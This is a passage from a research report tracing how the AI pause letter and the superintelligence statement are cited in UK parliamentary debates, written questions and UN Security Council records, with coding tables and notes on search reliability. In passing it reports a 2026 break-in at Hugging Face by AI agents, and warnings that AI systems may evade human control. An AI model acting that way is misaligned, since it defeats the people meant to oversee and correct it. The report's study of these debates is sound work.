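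None of the debate's first nine speakers mentioned the letter, published four months earlier, though several were alarmed about AI (Hansard, 2023). Even the most worried of them asked for regulation rather than a pause. Lord Ravensdale, who opened the debate, compared the arrival of superintelligence to the arrival of Cortés's ships among the Aztecs. He wanted a new research organisation and a law giving regulators more powers. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, said that AI researchers and company leaders were shouting "Fire!" and quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction in full. He asked for risk assessments, outside audits and incident reports.

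The count for this debate covers only those nine speeches and the start of Clement-Jones's, so it could rise. UK Parliament's summary, *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), lists Clement-Jones among the speakers but does not quote him, so it would not have led readers to the mention. It quotes Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, who promised protections for the public "without holding businesses back" from using AI. In that passage, he neither accepts nor rejects a pause.

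### One MP in December 2025

MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025, seven weeks after the release of the superintelligence statement, in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote on the subject. One of the sixteen speakers cited the statement (Hansard, 2025).

Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, said that Hinton and Bengio had called for a prohibition on "research and development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "with some degree of human and democratic control". The two names and the condition about scientific consensus show that he was clearly describing the Statement on Superintelligence. S. 4214 also names only these two scientists.

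Lake's version differs from the original statement in two ways. The original would prohibit the development of superintelligence, while his wording adds research, which would include much work that never leaves a laboratory. He also replaced "strong public buy-in" with democratic control, a different and possibly harder condition to meet, since the public could support a technology it does not control.

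The code is "demand" because Lake went on to ask the government to bring the United States and China together at a safety summit. He thought a prohibition would work only if it was global. He wanted the same prohibition as the signatories but was more specific about how to achieve it.

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked members of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI development, for helping him prepare. He quoted Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell separately, and then the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. But he cited neither core statement and did not ask for a pause; he wanted an AI bill and perhaps a select committee on AI. A search for signatories' names would therefore produce three false matches in his speech. A search for "Russell" would also return the MP Sarah Russell, who spoke about gender bias.

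Two other speakers opposed a halt but didn't connect it to the statement. Shockat Adam said the question about AI was "not whether to halt its progression" but how to make it safe. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, thought it naive to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI development. That is a serious objection to Lake's global prohibition, but it isn't coded "rebuttal" because Spencer wasn't discussing the statement.

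The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered Lake and two other MPs together. He said the UK was working with allies to raise security standards, share scientific insights and shape "responsible norms". He did not say whether the government would support a prohibition.

Narayan also said that the government wanted to regulate most AI at the point of use, with sector regulators mainly supervising the banks, hospitals and other organisations that apply it. Both core statements ask for limits on development, before anyone uses the system. A government that regulates only the use of AI can hardly adopt even part of either demand, which may be one reason ministers repeatedly answered a different question.

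### Two letters in one speech

Lord Fairfax raised the subject again in the House of Lords Grand Committee on 8 January 2026. He began with a warning by the head of MI5 about AI systems that might evade human control. He then asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international agreement to prohibit it (Hansard, 2026).

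This is close to what the superintelligence statement demands, but without the two conditions for lifting the prohibition. Fairfax again quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence, which does not ask for a prohibition, and did not cite the superintelligence statement, which was then eleven weeks old. Lord Goldsmith and Baroness Ritchie also referred to the Center's sentence, and both noted that the heads of AI companies had signed it. The peers were trying to persuade a government that wanted AI investment, and those signatures probably helped them more than citing a statement closer to their own demand would have.

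Goldsmith was the only one of the thirteen speakers to cite a core statement. After the sentence on extinction, he cited the pause letter as "a separate letter signed by Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak" and quoted its opening about "profound risks to society and humanity". He said it called for a moratorium on the next generation of AI "until we know more about it".

Goldsmith left out the six-month term and the date and spoke in the present tense, so his listeners could easily have thought that Musk and Wozniak wanted to stop whatever came next in 2026.

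The code is "warning" because Goldsmith used the letter to show that people who know the technology are afraid of it. Later in the speech, he asked the government to acknowledge the existential risk, support a prohibition on superintelligence, and consider who should have access to advanced chips, but he did not base these requests on the letter. A second coder might treat the whole speech as one argument and choose "demand".

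Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that Goldsmith was "absolutely right that we have to look at the advantages that AI brings". Goldsmith had acknowledged those advantages in one sentence and spent the rest of his speech on the dangers. Leong said that safety "is not about stopping progress" and did not mention the pause letter.

Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether regulating AI at the point of use gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong answered that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still trying to find out which to regulate. He also doubted that a single bill could cover everything. Unlike Narayan, he left open the possibility of regulating development.

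### The debate on a moratorium

Three weeks later, on 29 January, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had to propose "an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI". Of the debates counted, this one was the closest in subject to the superintelligence statement, but only one of its eleven speakers clearly described the statement (Hansard, 2026).

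Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, told the House that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 members of civil society had signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence "until there is scientific and public consensus". Like Hunt, she thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support. She had not mentioned the statement when she spoke in the debate of 8 January.

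Foster's phrase "public consensus" suggests wider agreement than the original's "strong public buy-in". Her signature count falls between the two the Future of Life Institute has published, 71,390 and 134,015. If her count was accurate, the lower figure was already out of date by January.

This mention is coded "demand". Foster cited the statement as evidence that "global momentum is already here" and ended by urging the minister to lead international efforts to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

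Five of the ten members who spoke before the minister supported a moratorium or a prohibition: Hunt, Foster, Clement-Jones, Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not agree while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable, and Lord Patel said that moratoriums "will not work". Lord Markham opposed a one-sided moratorium. Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

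The supporters mostly relied on other evidence. Hunt cited Dario Amodei, a report by the government's AI Security Institute, and Demis Hassabis, who had said in Davos the week before that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries also paused. Strasburger cited a 2022 survey of AI researchers. The Bishop drew on Thomas Aquinas to argue that machines have intelligence without wisdom or love. He wanted a moratorium until machines had these virtues and people could shut them down safely, a condition that neither core statement contains.

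Much of the disagreement was about whether anyone could enforce a moratorium. Hunt pointed out that states had agreed to reduce nuclear weapons during the Cold War and that more than 98% of countries had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Markham replied that nuclear weapons had spread anyway, even though building them takes large facilities that other countries can observe. He thought superintelligence would need far fewer resources and be much easier to hide, so a ban in the West might hand it to North Korea or al-Qaeda.

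Goldsmith had partly answered this on 8 January, when he noted that the most advanced systems depend on chips made with scarce machines and installed in massive data centres. If superintelligence needs such data centres, a rogue state could not easily build it in secret, and Markham's comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker. The case for a moratorium depends heavily on how much computing power superintelligence would need, which neither man showed.

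Hunt had called the debate to obtain the government's position on a moratorium, but the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not give one. Her reply did not include the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence". She described the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under control. She would not speculate about legislation. She responded to Foster by name, but about the cyber risks mentioned earlier in Foster's speech.

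### The right words with the wrong source

Clement-Jones's wording was even closer to the superintelligence statement than Foster's, but he attributed it to another appeal. He said he had joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 300 prominent figures launched at the UN General Assembly. He said it included a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" on how to develop it safely.

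Those are almost exactly the two conditions in the superintelligence statement. Clement-Jones or someone who briefed him had probably read it and mixed up the two appeals. The strict count excludes the passage because he names a different source, but it probably reuses the statement's wording.

Goldsmith's speech of 8 January could also be mistaken for a citation of the statement. He referred to UK parliamentarians who wanted "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until people knew how to control it. The quoted words match the statement, but he attributed the demand to his colleagues.

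These passages make phrase searches of Hansard unreliable. The table shows what several obvious searches would find in the debates of December 2025 and January 2026.

| Search string | What it finds in the three debates |
|---|---|
| "Future of Life Institute" | Nothing |
| "Statement on Superintelligence" | Nothing |
| "Pause Giant AI Experiments" | Nothing |
| "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | Goldsmith, who attributes it to UK parliamentarians |
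| "strong public buy-in" | Clement-Jones, who attributes it to the Red Lines call |
| "broad scientific consensus" | Lake's real mention, and Clement-Jones again |

None of these strings finds Foster's mention or Goldsmith's reference to the pause letter. A search for "prohibition" near "superintelligence" would find Foster's, and "Musk" near "moratorium" would find Goldsmith's. For speeches, searching for the subject and then reading each debate in full is safer.

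### Newer evidence in June 2026

On 4 June 2026, peers debated whether Britain needed a single AI law for all sectors. None of the seventeen members who spoke before the minister cited a core statement, although some wanted controls on development. One bishop asked for "guardrails at the point of development". Another peer complained that the government had promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models but had still not legislated nearly two years later.

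That promise was in a King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws and carries much more weight than a written answer. According to the House of Lords record, a member asked the minister why the government had changed its approach. She replied that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors. If a government can drop a commitment like that, the two noncommittal answers of April 2023 are very weak evidence of what any later government would do.

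The next day, the Archbishop of Canterbury opened a longer debate on AI and human relationships. The count covers its first thirteen speeches but not the minister's reply. No core statement appears in those speeches, but Lord Knight of Weymouth urged the House to listen to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had called for "a brake" on AI the day before (Hansard, 2026). Two later speakers repeated Clark's point (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another recommended a recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, saying it would cause several sleepless nights. One peer, who invests in AI companies, could not understand "the long faces in this Chamber".

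By the summer of 2026, members who wanted AI companies to slow down had more recent evidence to cite than the open letters. Clark's remark was a day old, and several speakers drew on Pope Leo's new encyclical on AI. A legislator with a few minutes to speak will usually cite that week's news rather than a 2023 letter, even if the letter makes the same request.

### Statements that parliamentarians signed

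Members also signed campaign texts, such as ControlAI's statement and the September 2026 letter to the prime minister. Neither counts as an entry because no chamber debated or voted on it.

Members cite these letters and statements in the official record with varying accuracy. On 4 June, a peer who had signed up to ControlAI's campaign accurately described it as calling for "binding regulation on the most powerful models", as the British statement does not call for a ban.

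Clement-Jones told the House in January that ControlAI's campaign had the backing of more than 100 parliamentarians and that its proposals included banning deliberate superintelligence development. Both claims are true, but a listener would probably conclude that all of those parliamentarians had endorsed a ban. Goldsmith said outright that numerous parliamentarians had called for a prohibition. If he meant ControlAI's statement, he overstated what his colleagues had signed, though he may have had another text in mind.

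Hansard is a reliable record of what Goldsmith said about his colleagues but not evidence that he was right, so anyone measuring parliamentary support for a prohibition should check the text each member signed.

### Briefings and committee evidence

The House of Lords Library writes briefings for members before major debates, so a citation in one could reach many speakers. The briefing for the debate of 24 July 2023 (House of Lords Library, 2023) is a strong candidate for a mention because it covers the risks of advanced AI and appeared only four months after the pause letter. The briefing for 5 June 2026 (House of Lords Library, 2026) is a weaker candidate because its key points are about how many people use generative AI and whether chatbots affect human relationships. Camrose also referred to Library notes for the debate of 8 January 2026, which need checking too.

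The count does not cover select committee evidence or reports. The best place to start looking for citations there is the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, announced in the July 2023 debate that the committee was accepting written submissions and inviting technology companies, academics and regulators to give evidence. Some of those witnesses had probably signed the pause letter or written against it. Stowell wanted to separate hype from reality and warned against "doom-saying", so the committee's report might well contain a rebuttal of the letter.

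The count also excludes the text of Alex Sobel's September 2026 bill and any debate on it. These are the British documents most likely to cite the superintelligence statement, because the bill and the statement are about the same subject.

### Other parliaments

The search did not cover Canada, Australia, Ireland, the Netherlands, India or the European Parliament, so their absence from the table below is not evidence that politicians there ignored the statements.

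Canada is the most promising place to look next. Bengio works in Montreal and is an obvious witness for Canadian committees. ControlAI's campaign statement also appears to have a Canadian edition, since the German version contains a stray reference to Canada. A member who described the campaign statement in a debate might mention a core statement in the same speech.

All the records in the count are in English. An English search would work for most Australian and Irish debates, and for Canadian ones because Canada's Parliament publishes its proceedings in English and French. It would miss nearly all Dutch speeches, many in the European Parliament and some in India.

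Translating the search phrases would help only a little, because "public buy-in" has no single equivalent in Dutch or Hindi. Names are more useful search terms in languages that use the Latin alphabet. A search for "Hinton" or "Musk" near the local word for "prohibition" or "pause" should find many descriptions of the statements, which someone who knows the language can then read.

### Located entries

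As of 7 October 2026, the six entries contain six mentions of the pause letter and two of the superintelligence statement. The count covers four debates in full (10 December, 8 January, 29 January and 4 June), which contain 58 speeches, including the ministers' replies. Three of these speeches mention a core statement, and four mention the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction.

| Date | Document | Whose words | Core statement | Purpose code | Same measure as the statement? | Minister's reply |
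|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | Written question HL7071 | Member of the Lords; Foreign Office | Pause letter | Enquiry; background | Similar; through the UN Security Council | No position on a pause |
| 30 March 2023 | Written question 177714 | MP; Scully, minister | Pause letter | Enquiry; rebuttal | No; asks for a response | Doubts about signatures; existing policy "aligned" with the letter |
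| 24 July 2023 | Lords debate on advanced AI | Clement-Jones, member | Pause letter | Background | No | Nothing on the letter in Parliament's summary |
| 10 December 2025 | Westminster Hall debate on AI safety | Lake, member | Superintelligence statement | Demand | Yes, on a global scale | Work with allies on security standards |
| 8 January 2026 | Grand Committee debate on advanced AI | Goldsmith, member | Pause letter | Warning | No; wants a prohibition on superintelligence | Agreement about AI's advantages |
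| 29 January 2026 | Lords debate on a moratorium | Foster, member | Superintelligence statement | Demand | Yes, through international efforts | Cyber risks |
| 29 January 2026 | Same debate | Clement-Jones, member | Near miss; credits the Red Lines call | Demand, if counted | Yes | None on this point |
| 4 June 2026 | Lords debate on a cross-sector AI bill | None | None | None | None | Regulation at the point of use |
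| 5 June 2026 | Lords debate on AI and relationships | None in the first thirteen speeches | None | None | None | To be checked |
| July 2023 to June 2026 | Three Lords Library briefings | Library staff | To be checked | None yet | None yet | None |

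## Mentions in United Nations and other intergovernmental documents

The search found no confirmed mention of either core statement in an intergovernmental document, but it found one very likely mention in a March 2023 press release from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The finding of no confirmed mentions is based on only the full record of one Security Council meeting and about half of the main sitting of another. The search has not yet covered the UN's long reports on AI, whose footnotes and reference lists could easily include an open letter.

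### UNESCO's reply to the pause letter

UNESCO responded on 30 March 2023, the day after the press reported the pause letter. *UN agency calls on governments to implement global ethical framework for AI* (Musto, 2023) reports that the agency called on countries to implement its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence immediately. Musto links the call to "pleas by more than a thousand tech workers" for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Fox News quotes Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's director-general, as saying it was "high time to implement the strategies and regulations at national level".

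UNESCO therefore asked governments to put existing principles into practice, and it neither supported nor opposed a pause in the reported passages. It also said that the Recommendation provides all necessary safeguards, a bold claim for a text that member states had endorsed in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. British ministers responded similarly a few weeks later, answering questions about the letter by describing their existing policy.

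UNESCO's release may not refer to the letter, because the journalist could have made the connection herself. But CGTN (2023) made the same connection and also wrote of "over 1,000 tech workers", an odd description of signatories who included professors and the heads of companies. Both outlets probably took the phrase from UNESCO, though they could have taken it from the same news agency. Since every entry must be based on the official text, the release remains a candidate until someone checks it.

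If the release contains the phrase, the phrase meets the rule for unmistakable descriptions, because the demand, the date and the number of signatories together identify the letter. The mention would be in the text of the release, in the secretariat's words. The 193 member states, which all adopted the Recommendation, did not vote on the release.

The best purpose code would be "demand", because UNESCO used the letter as an occasion to ask governments for something, though not what the signatories wanted. A second coder might choose "rebuttal", reasoning that a pause is unnecessary if all the safeguards already exist.

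### Why a negotiated text may leave out a known letter

UNESCO's staff could react within a day because they did not have to negotiate their wording with 193 governments. A UN resolution takes much longer. Typically one state or a small group writes a draft, other delegations propose changes, and the sponsors revise it until it has enough support. If they want consensus, they need a text that no delegation will oppose, so a single determined government can often get a phrase removed. Sponsors who named the pause letter in a draft would lose little by deleting the name, since they could keep the idea.

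Several governments that oppose international control or heavy regulation of AI would have had reasons to object to citing a letter that asks governments to impose a moratorium. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Russia opposed any supranational body to oversee the technology, and the United Arab Emirates warned against overregulating it (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, official record, 2023). The United States opposed a global regulator at the Council's meeting in September 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

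Diplomats also prefer to cite texts that states have already accepted. In the July 2023 record, Brazil quotes a principle on autonomous weapons that treaty members had approved, and gives its document number. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the Russian representative both cite UNESCO's Recommendation. References to private appeals are much vaguer. Guterres agrees with "the large number of experts" who want to prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control, but he names no expert and no text. He may have been thinking of open letters, since the Future of Life Institute organised one on such weapons in 2015, but the record does not make this clear.

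Experts writing reports can cite whatever they find useful, but they usually want evidence about how AI behaves, and an open letter is mainly evidence of what its signatories think. The letter is more likely to appear in a footnote supporting a sentence such as "some researchers have called for a pause". A reference list alone doesn't show whether the experts agreed with the letter, disputed it or cited it in passing, so a researcher needs to check the sentence that cites it.

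A resolution may not mention a core statement because nobody proposed mentioning it or because another delegation had the mention removed. Earlier drafts, where they are public, can show which happened. The sponsors may also have borrowed an idea from the statement without trying to name it, which the drafts would not reveal.

### The Security Council in July 2023

None of the eighteen speakers at the Security Council meeting of 18 July 2023 named the pause letter or the Future of Life Institute, although the letter was only four months old and the speakers discussed extinction, loss of human control and a "pause button". The speakers were Guterres, two invited guests and the representatives of the Council's fifteen members. Britain chaired the meeting. Its Foreign Office had recently avoided a question in the Lords about pursuing a pause through the Council, and its foreign secretary did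 not raise the idea at the meeting.

Nobody in the chamber said that Elon Musk and others had demanded a pause. The Philippine News Agency's *UN holds first-ever talks on artificial intelligence* includes this as the reporter's background, which could give the impression that a speaker raised it.

Five passages come closest to the concerns in the letter.

| Speaker | Whose words | Passage | Why it is not a mention |
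|---|---|---|---|
| António Guterres | Secretariat | AI's creators have warned that "catastrophic and existential risks lie ahead" | No pause; fits the Center for AI Safety's statement better |
| Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Invited speaker | AI carries "a risk of causing human extinction" | No pause; he presents it as his personal view |
| Zhang Jun, China | Member state | Humankind needs "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments" | No signatory, date or organiser |
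| Manuel Gonçalves, Mozambique | Member state | Some models "surpass the understanding and control of their creators" | No pause; a common observation |
| Ferit Hoxha, Albania | Member state | "Some, more alarmist" have warned of risks to civilisation | No pause; he does not say who they are |

Zhang's "pause button" is the nearest thing to the letter's demand. But the signatories wanted laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems immediately, while Zhang, discussing how to test systems throughout their life cycle, wanted people to be able to stop AI at some later time. He may have meant a way to switch off a running system. He also said that leading companies should avoid developing risky technologies that might have serious negative consequences, which is closer to the letter in that it concerns development. But he credited no outside text, and he reminded the Council that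 China had already submitted two position papers on AI to the UN.

Zhang spoke in Chinese, and exact phrases in the English versions of his speech may be the interpreter's or translator's choice, so comparing them with the letter's wording is unreliable. For example, the official translation has him warning that AI could run away "like a wild horse", while Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* has "runaway horse".

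Mozambique's wording resembles the letter more closely. The letter warns of "digital minds that no one", not even their creators, can understand or reliably control, and Gonçalves used "understanding", "control" and "creators" in one short phrase. But these were ordinary words for a common worry in 2023, and Hoxha made nearly the same point about engineers who don't fully understand their models. California's AJR 6, by contrast, repeats entire sentences from the letter.

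Other speakers seemed to have little interest in stopping AI development. Ecuador's representative said the question could not be whether to support it, since it had advanced at breakneck speed and would continue to. Jack Clark of Anthropic, the other invited speaker, wanted governments to develop ways to test AI systems. He warned that any failed approach would start with "grand policy ideas" without good measurements to support them. He might have been thinking of the pause, but he didn't say so. By June 2026, he was calling for "a brake".

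None of the eighteen speakers cited the letter, although each could easily have done so, apparently because none thought it would help. Each government controlled its own speech, so negotiated drafting cannot explain the omission. The letter's absence from this record is therefore somewhat more informative than its absence from a resolution would be.

The letter may still have affected the meeting. Guterres attributed the warnings he mentioned only to AI's creators, and Hoxha attributed his to unnamed alarmists. Press coverage of the letter may have been one reason diplomats were discussing existential risk at all. The Center for AI Safety's statement, then seven weeks old and signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, is at least as plausible a reason. The record is consistent with either explanation, and with neither text having mattered.

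Brazil's representative read the Council an opening paragraph about the risks and benefits of AI, then said that ChatGPT had written it. If ChatGPT had reproduced a sentence from an open letter in that paragraph, the representative might not have known its source.

### A different statement in September 2025

The Security Council discussed AI again on 24 September 2025, four weeks before the superintelligence statement was published, so speakers could have cited only the pause letter. The letter does not appear in the first eleven speeches or most of the twelfth in the automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2025).

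Yoshua Bengio, an invited speaker, cited a public call for international "red lines" against unacceptable AI risks, which he and about 200 other people had endorsed earlier that week. He did not mention the pause letter, which he had also signed, so his speech is good evidence that omitting a statement does not imply ignorance of it. The red lines call also suited the audience better, since its aim was an agreement among governments, while the pause letter was two and a half years old and addressed first to laboratories.

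Bengio also presented findings from the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs. He said that more than 100 independent experts were working on it and that it identifies both areas of scientific agreement and differing views. He introduced the red lines call separately, as something he and others supported. Citations of his speech should keep the two separate as well, because not all of the report's contributors endorsed the appeals he signs.

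South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said that it was neither possible nor realistic "to reverse technological progress like the Luddites". He named nobody, though the remark sounds like a reply to people who want to halt AI. Neither core statement proposes to reverse progress already made.

Searching the automatic transcript by name is unreliable because it first gives Bengio's name as "Joshua Vencio" and later spells his surname "Benjio" and "Benzie". The UN warns that such transcripts are not official records, so even a clear mention in one would need to be confirmed in the official record. The debate continued in two further sittings (the first and second resumptions), which the count does not cover.

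### Company heads at the Council in September 2026

The evidence on the Council's AI meeting of 23 September 2026 comes from news reports, because no official record was found. None of the reports quotes a speaker naming a core statement. Reporters quote a few sentences from speeches that last several minutes, so they could easily have left out a reference to a letter.

Bengio, who had signed the superintelligence statement, spoke again eleven months after its release. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements on AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI. Licensing can keep a dangerous system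 from being built, but it is a milder demand than a ban on developing superintelligence.

Bengio's remarks are harder to attribute because he signed both core statements, co-chairs a scientific panel that the General Assembly created, and spoke as an invited guest. If the official record shows that he cited the superintelligence statement, the entry should be coded as an invited speaker's unless he was presenting a text that the panel had agreed on.

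AI company heads Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both called for a slower pace before this meeting, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, and Altman said the industry must not accept too much risk just because the benefits seem "too great and important to slow down", according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. Altman also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. This resembles the superintelligence statement's first condition, but that condition requires broad scientific consensus. Altman's remarks, as Xinhua reports them, did not specify who would judge the evidence.

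Diplomats who wanted to argue for caution had less need to cite an open letter, because they could now quote the developers in the room. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, did roughly that when he said technology leaders were telling governments that they could not prevent catastrophe alone, and that the leaders were right, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic report *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*.

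None of the member states' reported positions included a pause. Britain and France wanted more public control over AI, and China wanted stronger regulation and ways to respond to emergencies. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices.

Searches for "superintelligence" in UN records will also become less reliable. According to The Journal, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that week that his government would start calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so American speeches may now contain the term without referring to AI that outperforms humans. A search for the single word would also miss the 2023 record, which has "super-intelligence", and the 2025 transcript, which has "super intelligence".

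### Documents still to check

The scientific panel's publications are the most urgent to check. Days before the September 2026 meeting, the panel drew conclusions from the summer's break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents from OpenAI. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the panel found no guarantee that humans can reliably keep such agents under control. If that report is accurate, the panel's text would be a better test than the speeches of July 2023, because appointed experts wrote it jointly about the same danger that worries the signatories.

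The International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026 are the likeliest place for a citation in a reference list.

In July 2023, Guterres told the Security Council that his policy brief on a New Agenda for Peace would make recommendations on AI covering national strategies, military uses, counter-terrorism and a treaty on autonomous weapons. The recommendations he listed did not include a pause in training. That brief and his others could still cite the pause letter as background, so they need checking, as do the interim and final reports of the advisory body he announced at the same meeting.

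Documents negotiated by governments are less likely to cite an open letter. These include the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, and treaties and formal recommendations from the Council of Europe and the OECD. Both organisations also publish papers by staff and consultants, who have more freedom to cite a letter.

### Documents and results

As of 7 October 2026, there are no confirmed mentions in intergovernmental documents and one strong candidate. Documents marked "Unchecked" in the table could contain a mention.

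| Date | Document | Whose words | What the check covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | UNESCO press release | Secretariat | News reports of the release | Strong candidate for the pause letter, in the text; "demand" |
| 14 July 2023 | UK concept note for the Council, S/2023/528 | Member state | Nothing | Unchecked |
| 18 July 2023 | Security Council record, S/PV.9381 | Secretary-General, member states, invited speakers | Whole record | No mention |
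| 19 December 2024 | Security Council record, S/PV.9821 | Secretary-General, member states and others | Opening lines | Unchecked |
| 18 September 2025 | South Korean concept paper, S/2025/593 | Member state | Nothing | Unchecked |
| 24 September 2025 | Security Council meeting, automatic transcript | Secretary-General, member states, invited speakers | Eleven speeches and most of a twelfth | No mention; Bengio cites the red lines call |
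| September 2025 | Two resumed sittings of the same debate | Not established | Nothing | Unchecked |
| 23 September 2026 | Security Council meeting | Member states, invited speakers | News reports only | None reported; official record needed |
| From 2023 | Secretary-General's policy briefs | Secretariat | Nothing | Unchecked |
| From 2023 | Advisory Body's interim and final reports | Appointed experts | Nothing | Unchecked |
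| 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Member states | Nothing | Unchecked |
| 2025 and 2026 | International AI Safety Reports | Appointed experts | Nothing | Unchecked |
| 2025 and 2026 | UN scientific panel and global dialogue documents | Appointed experts; member states and others | One news report about the panel | Unchecked |
| From 2023 | OECD and Council of Europe papers | Member states, staff or consultants | Nothing | Unchecked |

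## How to test whether a mention shows influence

A mention proves that the writer or speaker knew about the statement, but not that the statement changed anything. Politicians often look for a quotation after they have made up their minds.

### Three uses of evidence

Officials may use outside evidence to decide what to do, to see a problem differently, or to justify a position they already hold, and the wording of a mention could be the same in all three cases. Suppose a senator mentions the pause letter in a bill. She may have read it and decided to propose a pause. She may have cared only about jobs until the letter made her worry about losing control of AI. Or she may have already wanted to stop data centres and asked her staff to find famous people who had called for a halt.

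Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use research, argued in 1977 that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", as quoted in *Carrie Conaway recommends “Research for policy’s sake”*.

In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, Boswell (2008) focuses mainly on justification and distinguishes two kinds. An organisation may cite experts to look competent in general, or to support a particular policy that others oppose. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, Boswell (2009) argues that policymakers are as likely to value expertise for these reasons as for improving policy.

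Boswell tells the types apart partly by whether an organisation publicises the research it uses. She expects an organisation that uses research to improve its work not to care whether anyone notices, while one that wants to win an argument will publicise the findings that suit it. Bills, speeches and ministers' answers are public, so a count of mentions in them will probably pick up a lot of justification and miss many of the other uses. A civil servant who changed her mind because of the pause letter would be more likely to say so in an internal memo.

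Boswell's theory is about bureaucracies and may not hold for legislatures. She illustrates it with the European Commission's work on immigration, a case she chose because it was likely to fit. She expects officials to cite experts mainly where both sides accept that evidence should settle the dispute, and less where popular support decides it. An open letter can be useful in either setting because it is partly expert opinion and partly a petition. S. 4214, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a moratorium on data centres, names two famous scientists, while Baroness Foster told the Lords how many people had signed.

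### What research on citations and witnesses shows

Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018), in *Does citation matter?*, tested whether citations in policy documents show that research made a difference. They collected 86 New South Wales government documents on childhood obesity, produced between 2000 and 2015, and read each citation in context. Forty-seven percent of the documents cited obesity research, usually to support an argument or policy choice. The researchers often could not tell whether the research had affected the policy. They concluded that a citation shows that the writers had access to a study and found it relevant, but not necessarily that it had an impact.

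Sometimes the influence was clear because the document disclosed it. One government submission stated that reports from a research centre had provided much of its information and that it had copied parts of them word for word.

Repeated citation was harder to interpret. Two of the studies appeared in eight documents each, and Newson and colleagues could not see why officials cited some studies on the harms of obesity more than similar ones. They suggest officials may have copied citations from earlier documents. The California Assembly's staff did this when they reprinted the Senate staff's passage about the pause letter, and so did the drafters of H.R. 9442, the House copy of S. 4214. The Australian study covers one subject in one state, and only one researcher did the coding, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. But its main difficulty, that one can rarely tell from a citation why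 someone included it, would be at least as great with open letters.

Which party controls a committee also affects what it cites. Alexander Furnas and his co-authors matched 424,199 scientific references in American policy documents to the works cited, according to The Journalist's Resource. IFLScience's *Dramatic Differences Exist In How Republicans And Democrats Use Science When Policymaking* quotes their estimate that documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times more likely to cite science than those from Republican-controlled ones. If citations of the superintelligence statement rose after Democrats won a chamber, the change of control alone could explain the increase.

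The parties also cite different work. Only 6.7% of nearly 200,000 scientific papers in a related study were cited by both sides, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that documents citing these shared papers tended to have more policy influence. This is a correlation, and important documents may simply be researched more carefully. The finding also may not extend to the superintelligence statement, even though both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed it, because an open letter is not a scientific paper.

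Testimony in Congress depends on whom committees invite. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You) covers 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. The committee's chair has the final say over most witnesses, but the minority party can call its own on at least one day of each hearing. In House hearings on legislation, committees invited a larger share of witnesses from think tanks and universities when they had no particular bill before them, and a larger share from unions, trade associations and membership groups when they did.

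An expert who cites the pause letter while a committee is still exploring a subject is more likely to change minds than a witness who cites it in support of a finished bill. The 2023 Senate hearings were exploratory, which makes it more significant that neither Yoshua Bengio nor Stuart Russell argued there for the letter, although both had signed it.

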